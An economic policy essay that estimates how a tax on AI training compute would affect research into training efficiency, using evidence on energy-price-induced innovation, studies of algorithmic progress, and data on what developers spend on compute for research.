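Much of the improvement in air conditioners would have happened anyway, so crediting all of it to energy prices would overstate their effect more than threefold. Judging a compute tax by the total rise in efficiency would overstate the tax's effect in the same way.

Manufacturers of room air conditioners and water heaters barely responded to energy prices until the government required labels showing energy use. After that, they responded about as strongly as theory predicts. Central air conditioners don't fit this pattern well. Their makers responded strongly without labels, perhaps because buyers look more carefully at a large purchase. An AI developer uses the training methods it develops and knows what it spends on compute, so it should respond to compute prices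 more as the manufacturers did once labels were required.

### Cars and power plants

*Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tracked car companies' patents across 80 countries and found that companies facing higher fuel prices, taxes included, produced more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and fewer for combustion engines. ITIF's *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation?*, which summarizes a later review by Popp, gives figures that appear to come from this study: 10% higher fuel prices led to 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. The increase in clean patents implies an η of about 1, the highest in this literature.

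The evidence from car patents probably overstates how much a compute tax would increase research on training efficiency. An electric car replaces gasoline rather than using it more efficiently. The closest equivalent for compute is a method that replaces FLOPs with something else, such as worked examples that a developer pays experts to write. An algorithm that gets more capability from each FLOP is closer to a more fuel-efficient combustion engine, and patents for combustion engines fell. Those patents cover all kinds of engine improvements, so the fall doesn't prove that work on fuel efficiency declined, but it gives little reason to expect a large response to a compute tax.

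Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence. Companies that had invented clean technology were more likely to keep doing so, and they benefited from clean inventions made around them. If the same holds for AI, developers that already work hard on efficiency would respond most to a tax.

Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, studied the inventors behind the patents. Natural gas competes with solar, wind and nuclear power, so expensive gas makes inventions in those fields more valuable. Gas is hard to ship, so its price can differ between continents. After American companies learned to extract gas from shale, the price in North America dropped in 2009 and stayed low, while for years there was no such drop elsewhere. This let Dugoua and Gerarden compare inventors whose employers faced different prices in the same year.

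They found that a 10% higher gas price led inventors already active in clean energy to produce about 5% more clean patent families, a family being the set of patents that cover one invention. Their basic estimates ranged from 0.39% to 0.64% more families for each 1% increase in price, depending on how they counted patents and whether they allowed for the stage of an inventor's career. When they used only the price difference caused by shale gas, the estimates were 0.30% to 0.51% for a simple count and 0.70% to 0.96% for patents weighted by how often others cited them. They suggest that people expected the shale price to last, and that a lasting price has more influence on risky research that could yield important inventions. Shale gas lowered prices, however, so applying the result to a tax assumes that inventors add research when prices rise as readily as they drop it when prices fall.

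Dugoua and Gerarden simulated a carbon price of $51 per ton, which would make gas 54% more expensive, and predicted 26% more clean patents over ten years. Inventors who already had a clean patent accounted for 71% of the increase, and most of the rest came from people who had never patented anything. Newcomers' share of the increase was smaller than usual, since about half of all clean patents came from people with no earlier clean patent. Experienced inventors from outside energy did not respond measurably. In the version published in 2025, Dugoua and Gerarden kept the conclusion that established clean inventors drive the response.

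Most energy inventors specialize, and only about 10% worked on both clean technology and fossil fuels or combustion. AI researchers can probably change direction more easily, since designing a larger model and designing one that needs less compute take much the same tools. That would make η higher for compute. But if the response depends on experts already in the field, it can't grow much faster than their number.

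### What energy-saving research displaced

Most of these studies show that expensive energy redirected invention. Whether it produced more invention in total is less clear.

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) used data for the whole US economy in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* and found that firms could hardly replace energy with machines or labor in the short run. They also found that energy-saving technical change rose sharply when the oil shocks hit, and that over longer periods it allowed the economy to substitute away from energy to a significant degree.

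Nobody directly observes energy-saving technical change across a whole economy. Hassler and colleagues inferred it by assuming a formula for how the economy turns energy, capital and labor into output, then calculating how much technology must have changed to explain the data. Other changes, such as a shift toward services that need little energy, could therefore appear in their estimate as better technology.

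A finding in their earlier paper, *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), matters more for a compute tax. Over the medium run, technology that saved capital and labor advanced more slowly when energy-saving technology advanced faster. Firms seem to have given up some progress elsewhere to save energy. A developer whose researchers turn to saving FLOPs may likewise neglect data quality, reliability or new abilities. Algorithmic efficiency would then rise by less than the growth in efficiency research suggests, because some of the neglected work would also have improved performance per FLOP.

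Patent counts can wrongly suggest that a policy set research back, as Popp's work on power plants shows. Before 1990, the US government required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulfur dioxide. Inventors made the scrubbers cheaper to run but had no reason to make them remove more. After the 1990 Clean Air Act introduced tradable permits for sulfur emissions, inventors patented fewer scrubber technologies, but those inventions increased the share of sulfur that scrubbers removed.

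### Weaker effects from carbon prices

Carbon prices are a closer parallel to a compute tax than oil shocks are, because governments impose them, but the evidence that they induce invention is weaker.

Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, studied the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. It covered only installations above certain sizes, so they could compare regulated companies with similar unregulated ones. Regulated companies increased their low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% without reducing other patenting, which is some evidence against the displacement that Hassler and colleagues found. But these companies produced only a small part of Europe's low-carbon inventions, so the total rose by just under 1%. A compute tax would apply to companies that do a larger share of the relevant research, since those with the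 largest training runs do much of the research on training.

Lilliestam, Patt and Bersalli (2021), in *The effect of carbon pricing on technological change for full energy decarbonization*, reviewed studies of carbon prices in the EU, New Zealand, British Columbia and the Nordic countries. Some studies found that power companies switched to cleaner fuels in existing plants, but none found what the reviewers considered a noteworthy effect on technological change. However, the reviewers were looking for technology that could eliminate emissions entirely, which is a high standard. An invention that cut a plant's fuel use by 5% would do little to meet it, but a compute tax might encourage gains of that kind, such as a 5% cut in the FLOPs needed for a given model.

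Carbon prices in these schemes were often low or unstable, and companies could reasonably doubt that they would last. According to ITIF's summary, environmental policy has to be consistent and credible before companies will invest in response. The weak results are therefore little guide to the effect of a high, stable price, but they are good evidence against assuming that any tax with a plausible purpose will greatly increase invention.

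### What carries over to compute

The estimates come from different technologies and measure slightly different things, so an average would be meaningless.

| Source | What responded to the price | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Popp (2002), first year | Energy's share of US patents | 0.06 |
| Popp (2002), long run | Energy's share of US patents | 0.35 |
| Popp (1999), two years of prices | Energy's share of US patents | 0.59 |
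| Dugoua and Gerarden | Clean patents by active inventors | about 0.5 |
| ITIF, on cars | Clean car patents | about 1 |
| Schmitz | Energy's share of patents, several countries | none significant |

For a lasting price increase, any elasticity from 0 to 1 is defensible, and 0.35 to 0.5 has the best support. In that narrower range, a permanent 50% increase in the price of compute would lead to 15% to 22% more efficiency research. A forecaster would still have to convert that extra research into a gain in efficiency.

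That range assumes that compute buyers' demand elasticity is similar to energy buyers', which is usually below 1. If developers' elasticity (ε) is above 1, η could be negative.

Patents are another weak point in the comparison. Popp used them to measure invention, assuming that energy inventors patented their work at a fairly steady rate. AI developers keep many of their training methods secret, and researchers publish many others as papers. A tax would make efficient methods more valuable, so a developer might hide one it would otherwise have published. Observers could then see fewer new methods even as developers found more. Secrecy could also weaken the response to a tax, because developers that can't see their rivals' methods may spend their extra research money rediscovering them, whereas Popp's inventors could build on one another's patents.

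Two differences suggest that a compute tax would prompt a smaller response than the oil shocks did. First, energy was cheap before 1973, and many firms had probably ignored easy savings, whereas AI developers have had reason to economize on compute all along. Second, AI developers need compute to test new methods, so a tax would make their research more expensive, while an engineer can design a better air conditioner without using much electricity.

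How long a tax lasts may matter more than its rate. Oil prices rose and fell, and the inventors Popp studied had to guess from experience where prices would settle. A tax law states its rate in advance, so developers could respond as soon as they believed the rate would hold. But they would also consider whether the next election might lead to repeal. A developer that expects repeal within two years has little reason to start research that takes two years to produce savings, and might delay its largest training run instead. If Dugoua and Gerarden are right that lasting prices have more influence on ambitious research, a tax that looks temporary would mostly encourage small improvements.

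The long lags in the energy studies probably don't apply to AI. Appliance makers needed up to two years to redesign and retool for a single model, and longer for a whole product line. A training method is software, so a developer can use it in its next training run. Under Popp's lag, the elasticity three years after a price increase is about 0.15. If AI developers adjusted four times as fast, it would be about 0.32, close to the full long-run response. A faster field could also exhaust its easy discoveries sooner. Energy patenting began to decline about five years after the first oil shock, and at four times the speed the decline would begin after little more than a year.

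## Which efficiency gains a tax on FLOPs would reward

A tax on FLOPs would reward only some of the ways AI developers can economize on training, so efficiency can't be treated as a single quantity, as it can in energy studies. Some methods reach the same capability with fewer FLOPs. Others make each FLOP faster or cheaper, or move part of the work to a stage that the tax doesn't cover.

### What different methods save

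Better architectures, optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training), and data all reduce the FLOPs a developer needs for a given capability. For example, a mixture-of-experts architecture saves FLOPs by dividing the network into parts and using only a few of them for each token. Better data saves FLOPs because the model learns more from each token.

FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the main calculations in a language model, cuts training time and energy but not the FLOP count, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Lower-precision arithmetic stores numbers with fewer digits, so a chip can do more operations per second. Software for parallel training keeps thousands of chips busy on the same run.

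The form of the tax matters for methods like these. Suppose again that a run takes 10²⁶ FLOP and costs $100 million. A charge of 50 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP adds $50 million, and so does a 50% tax on training spending. If the developer trains the same model either way, a new method saves it the following amounts:

| Effect of the method | No tax | Charge per FLOP | Tax on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the FLOPs needed | $50 million | $75 million | $75 million |
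| Halves the cost of each FLOP | $50 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Moves half the FLOPs outside training at the same cost | none | $25 million | $25 million |

A tax on FLOPs does not increase the reward for faster software or cheaper chips, and it reduces that reward if the developer responds with a smaller run. A tax on spending, by contrast, rewards every kind of saving.

The difference between the two taxes also grows over time. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If the amount of computation a dollar buys, counting all costs, grew at that rate for three years, 10¹⁸ FLOP would cost about 30 cents instead of a dollar. The 50% tax would then be about 15 cents, while the fixed charge would still be 50 cents, more than the computation itself.

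A tax law would also have to define what it counts. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes the time and power a developer spends from "logical compute", the work a model would need if it used its whole network for every token, at one uniform precision. A mixture-of-experts design reduces the time and power but not the logical compute, so a tax on logical compute would give developers no reason to adopt one. Sammet and Wale's tax on parameters times data has the same flaw unless it counts only the parameters used for each token. If the law instead counted the operations chips perform, using only a tenth of a model's parameters for each token would cut the tax by roughly nine-tenths. But a literal count of floating-point operations would miss any training done in integer arithmetic.

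### Work that moves outside the training run

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher." Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with only 3% of the training compute. Training both models, however, took 103% of the compute used to train BERT alone. Distillation therefore saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has many students. Under a training tax, the student's developer would pay very little. The compute used to generate the teacher's outputs could also go untaxed, because a narrowly drafted law would treat it as use of a finished model.

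Developers can also let a model compute more when it answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from this and from other techniques applied after initial training. The main example is reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. By an estimate in Ho's essay, early reasoning models gained about as much on some benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A well-drafted tax would cover the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, since that is still training, but the reasoning itself takes place during use.

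A developer can shift work in this direction without inventing anything. A small model trained on a lot of data can match a larger model trained on less, and it is cheaper to run. Developers therefore train small models for much longer than they would if they were only minimizing training compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates this overtraining at up to 100 times for frontier models.

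Developers could save a lot of training compute by training larger models on less data. Gundlach and colleagues reproduce a standard formula for how loss depends on parameters and data. By that formula, a model with 100 times the ideal amount of data per parameter needs about 4.5 times as much training compute as the best-balanced model with the same loss. A taxed developer training such a model could cut its training FLOPs by more than three quarters by making the model 4.7 times as large. The larger model would take more compute to run, both when people used it and during reinforcement learning, when it generates a lot of text. The formula may be inaccurate so far from the ideal balance, and few developers would go that far. Still, the FLOPs subject to the tax could fall substantially without any new methods.

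### How fast training requirements have fallen

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the usual historical reference. It analyzed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or by half every eight months. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

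*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) got a higher figure by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. To isolate the effect of compute, it compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation share methods and data. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 points. Leading models gained about 0.30 points a year beyond what their extra compute could explain, which is equivalent to using about six times as much compute each year (10^(0.30/0.39) ≈ 6).

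The compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but this estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation is used. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold annual reduction and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because their training compute doesn't include the teacher model's.

Ho's best guess in the February essay, which includes post-training, is about tenfold a year, though he warns that this guess could easily change. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the model that has used the least compute so far to reach each level of capability. This measures how quickly followers can match existing capabilities, and it gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

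Patel and Han ran experiments instead of collecting data on released models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe and one public dataset, then trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data alone gave a 12-fold gain, and better recipes alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold product of the two separate gains.

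| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5–64×) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6× (1–50×) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, best guess | 10× (2–50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |

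Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions, and some from poor data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and estimates fitted to only a handful of models can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, compute efficiency would improve 240-million-fold in a year.

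The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out a subtler problem with the 2024 study, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. If those with the most compute also had the best methods, the study could have confused the effects of the two, and the true rate could be several times slower. A simpler check supports a moderately fast rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of twofold to fivefold a year.

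None of these figures measures the price of using a model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly fivefold to tenfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. For example, the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, fell threefold in eight months of 2025.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove the effects of hardware and competition, and attributes the remaining gain of about threefold a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that figure beside the eight-month halving time and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The numbers look similar, but the threefold figure is for the cost of running a model, not training it. The two costs can move in opposite directions, since overtraining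 a model makes it more expensive to train but cheaper to run.

All this progress took place while compute was getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year and its cost 3.5-fold, so the price per FLOP has fallen by about 30% a year. Developers' growing compute bills can explain why they worked on efficiency even as the price fell, because a 1% efficiency gain is worth about 1% of the bill. Much of the progress made after a tax would therefore have happened without it.

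### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They started with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one component at a time to measure its effect. Their test model had only 3.6 million parameters and was a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They swapped in older components, retuned the size of the training steps, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

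Most changes had little effect. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range. A modern optimizer gave 1.67-fold, and the choice of schedule for the training steps made less than 5% difference. The gains also overlapped, so four changes whose separate gains multiply to 3.55-fold gave only 1.33-fold together.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that many language models used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, while a transformer can look directly at any earlier token. At this small scale, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total gain was only 76-fold, about 290 times too small.

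The missing factor could come from methods that help more in larger runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, 1.9 is the estimated minimum loss for any model, and b measures how quickly the loss approaches that minimum as compute rises. The value of b was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. According to the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4, and the advantage reaches roughly 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

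A transformer with older versions of four components had a b of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. The newer versions of those components therefore save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that data should grow as fast as model size, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it was based on small experiments. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the compute needed only slightly at 10²⁰ FLOP, but by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. This calculation assumes that developers had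 followed the earlier advice, which is unclear for many models.

At that 2023 scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers improves efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

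Measured efficiency can therefore rise for years without any new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant twice that of ordinary transformers.

These totals are extrapolated from experiments that used less than about 10¹⁸ FLOP per run, some four orders of magnitude below the 2023 scale. If the gap between the two values of b were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the same two changes would still account for most of it. I find the direction of the result much more convincing than the 3,360-fold estimate.

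### What smaller runs would change

If a tax keeps runs small, methods that work best at large scale save less, though a moderate tax would make only a modest difference. Suppose a new method's advantage over today's transformers grows with scale as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. If the tax made a run 30% smaller, that advantage would be about 13% smaller. If runs kept growing fivefold a year, the tax would also delay the developer's first run of the original size by less than three months.

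A strict cap would have a different effect, because the same advantage would shrink by 93% in a run a thousandth of the size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues on similar grounds that a cap on training runs would hold up better than expected by people who assume that compute requirements fall threefold every year regardless of scale.

The list of methods that favor large runs may be longer than Gundlach and colleagues thought. They treated the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant twofold, but Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, both growing with compute. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning works better at scale, though nobody has measured this cleanly. Such methods are less useful in small runs, and they are also harder to find because they can look unimpressive in small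 experiments.

Better data, by contrast, seems to help small models most. Patel and Han suggest this is because small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study that found it best not to filter data at all once compute is large enough. A tax that kept runs small would therefore make data selection more valuable, and this may be where most of the remaining gains are. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data has driven most of what people call algorithmic progress, although he sees new architectures and optimizers starting to contribute more. Patel and Han's results for 2019 to 2025 agree with him, at least for small runs. Their period is also a better guide to the future than one that starts in 2012, which would include the one-time switch from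 LSTMs to transformers.

Efficiency has also improved quickly at a fixed, modest level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Because this figure measures time, it may include gains from software that runs the same FLOPs faster, which a per-FLOP tax would not reward.

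Researchers also made their discoveries while training runs were growing quickly, so they had good reason to look for methods that work at scale. A tax that kept runs small might turn some of them toward methods that work best in small runs. Past research doesn't show how many such methods there are, because few leading developers had reason to look for them. Some current work would become less useful, however. Patel and Han think many model improvements mainly helped by keeping very large runs stable and making more compute usable, and a developer that plans smaller runs needs them less.

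## Why efficiency research itself needs compute

Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a new training method will save compute. They train a small model with the method and another without it, compare the results, and repeat the comparison at larger sizes to see whether the saving persists. Most ideas fail at some stage, and a developer will want to see the rest work near full scale before using them in its next model. These experiments use the same kind of chips as the final training run, so a tax that covers research compute makes them more expensive.

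### What developers spend on experiments

Developers spend far more compute on experiments and other preparatory work than on the final runs that produce their released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public, the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models, whose training compute is hard to estimate. The remaining spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

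More recent figures from Anthropic fit this pattern. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Under Denain and Wu's mid-range assumptions about chip prices and utilization, a pretraining run of that size costs about $250 million. Four such runs would cost less than a quarter of what Anthropic spent on R&D compute in those six months, though reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP and the largest models may have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

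A tax on all R&D compute would therefore have a base roughly four to ten times as large, in dollars, as a tax on final runs alone. Experiments account for a smaller share of FLOPs than of spending because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do, as jobs fail and researchers stop to look at results. If OpenAI's other R&D work kept its chips half as busy as the final runs did, it would account for about 82% of the FLOPs, compared with 90% of the spending. A charge per FLOP would fall somewhat less heavily on experiments than a tax on spending would.

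Only part of this compute goes to efficiency research, and nobody outside the companies knows how large that part is.

### How little compute past methods needed

Published research gives a very different impression of how much compute it takes to find a better method. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) identified 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOPs used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

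Many of the totals are tiny. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. At the earlier examples' round price of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, they would cost $40 today, and a tax of 50 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP would add $20.

Barnett found that a strict cap on compute, set at the amount used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of these innovations. So would a cap on hardware at eight H100s, an Nvidia chip that leading developers use by the tens of thousands. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A tax is milder than a cap because a developer can always pay it, so the same evidence suggests that a tax would prevent very few discoveries of this kind.

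However, a FLOP tax would not reward most of the innovations that needed the least compute. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of FLOPs, and many of these save time or memory, not FLOPs. Researchers can check such a method without training a whole model, because its output is mathematically identical to that of the method it replaces. A method that reaches the same capability with fewer FLOPs usually changes what the model learns, so researchers have to train models to find out whether the change does any harm.

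A $40 transformer is also hard to reconcile with the billions of dollars that developers spend on R&D compute. Barnett's caveats explain a good part of the gap. He counted only the experiments in the final papers, so he missed failed attempts and early explorations. He also counted only the paper that introduced each method, although later researchers may have used much more compute to show that it worked at scale. And he had no data on post-training methods or on methods that laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic developed in secret.

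Barnett also didn't weight the innovations by how much compute they saved, so half of them may not account for half of the progress. The transformer took little compute to test and was very valuable, but small experiments had suggested a different conclusion from the Chinchilla correction.

Compute requirements have also been rising. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the FLOPs used to develop each one grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew 2.14-fold. The amount of computing a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year over the period, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. If the trend continues, the median innovation will require 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, that would cost $1 million, excluding failed attempts, and the tax would add $500,000. Large developers could easily afford this,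 but many university groups could not.

Barnett expects that if compute were scarce, researchers would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. He thinks they might also turn to methods that take less compute to develop and suit models trained with less compute. His figures show how much compute researchers used when it was plentiful, which may be much more than they needed.

### Whether more researchers could replace experiments

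A developer that cuts its research compute might make up for the loss by hiring more researchers, who could design experiments more carefully or work out in advance which ideas are worth testing. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers' labor, denoted here by σ.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* has the only direct estimates of σ. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, training compute and the rental price of chips. They measured how much research compute per employee rose when compute became cheaper relative to wages. For example, σ is 2 if a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages goes with a 2% rise in compute per employee.

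Their baseline model gives a σ of 2.58. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor, as companies do when they can easily substitute one input for the other.

Their alternative model assumes that researchers learn what they need from experiments near the frontier scale, so it measures experiments as research compute divided by the compute of a final run. A laboratory whose research compute and final runs both grow tenfold can run no more of these experiments than before. Although each FLOP became cheaper, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The laboratories didn't replace such experiments with people, so the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra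 staff achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two models lead to different conclusions because they rest on opposite explanations of the same decade. In the baseline, laboratories bought more research compute as it got cheaper, whereas in the alternative they kept paying for useful experiments even as those got more expensive.

Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the alternative estimate "could be badly wrong" because of it. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs. A different constant ratio would not change either estimate,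 but a ratio that shifted over the decade would. The baseline result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1.

In these models, a 50% tax would lead developers to use 65% less research compute per researcher if σ is 2.58 and wages don't change. Research would continue with more people and fewer experiments. But if all the taxed developers tried to hire from the same small pool of experts, wages would rise and compute per researcher would fall by much less.

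If σ is near zero, hiring doesn't help, but in the alternative model a tax need not slow research. Suppose a tax leads a developer to make both its final run and its research budget 30% smaller. Each near-frontier experiment is then also 30% smaller, so the developer can run as many as before. Research slows only if the developer cuts its research budget by a larger percentage than its final run, as it might if it had to match the model of an untaxed rival.

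Barnett's trend suggests the truth is somewhere in between. Frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If experiments had to keep pace with them, the compute behind each innovation should have grown fivefold too, but he found about half that. Small experiments evidently remain informative as final runs grow, though less so than if size didn't matter. This is a loose comparison, since many of the innovations he studied came from researchers who had no frontier-sized run to keep up with.

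### When the cost rises faster than the reward

A single calculation can combine a tax's effects on the reward and the cost of efficiency research. The calculation is new and rests on assumptions rather than data.

As before, q is the price of compute including the tax, and the reward for a 1% efficiency gain is proportional to q^(1 − ε). Now let s be compute's share of the cost of efficiency research, with salaries making up the rest. In the simplest case, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, σ is 1 and s stays the same when prices change. If the tax covers research compute and salaries don't move, the cost of a given amount of research is proportional to q^s. Dividing the reward by the cost gives

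reward ÷ cost is proportional to q^(1 − ε − s)

If developers do more research when this ratio rises, **the tax increases efficiency research only if s is below 1 − ε**. For a 50% tax and an ε of 0.5, the results are:

| Compute's share of research cost, s | Change in reward | Change in research cost | Change in reward relative to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +22% | none | +22% |
| 0.5 | +22% | +22% | none |
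| 0.7 | +22% | +33% | −8% |

The first row also applies to a tax that exempts experiments, whatever their share of research costs. In the last row, the tax reduces the incentive to look for efficiency improvements, even though it makes them more valuable.

The disputed value of σ matters less here than s. A 1% rise in the price of compute raises the cost of research by about s percent whether or not labor can replace compute, because substitution saves little when the price has barely changed. Even with a 50% tax, the middle row changes only to −2% if σ is zero and to +3% if σ is 2.58.

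Whether experiments can shrink along with the final run matters more, and in Whitfill and Wu's alternative model they can. The size of the run is proportional to q^(−ε), so the cost of a near-frontier experiment rises only as q^(1 − ε), and the ratio of reward to cost is proportional to q^((1 − ε)(1 − s)). With an ε of 0.5, a 50% tax raises the ratio by 11% if s is 0.5 and by 6% if s is 0.7. The tax encourages research whenever ε is below 1, though less than it would if experiments were exempt.

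Estimates of s are rough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that a cost-minimizing developer spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes, so spending shares are a guide to s. It cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which leaves up to two thirds for compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, which implies an s of 0.45. Both figures describe AI research in general, and efficiency research could need more or less compute.

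If s is 0.45, the tax passes the stricter test only when ε is below 0.55. If s is two thirds, ε must be below one third. The tax could pass for a developer with a fixed capability target, but it would fail for one with a fixed budget or an equally taxed rival, because ε is then about 1. A tax on all R&D compute therefore looks more likely to leave efficiency research roughly unchanged, or to reduce it, than to increase it sharply.

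For most energy inventors, s was close to zero, so the energy studies are a better guide to a tax that exempts experiments than to one that covers them.

### When AI systems do the research

So far s has depended on how spending splits between chips and salaries, but AI systems now do some of the work that salaries pay for. Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This work runs on chips, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its R&D compute in one week of that month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety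 Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

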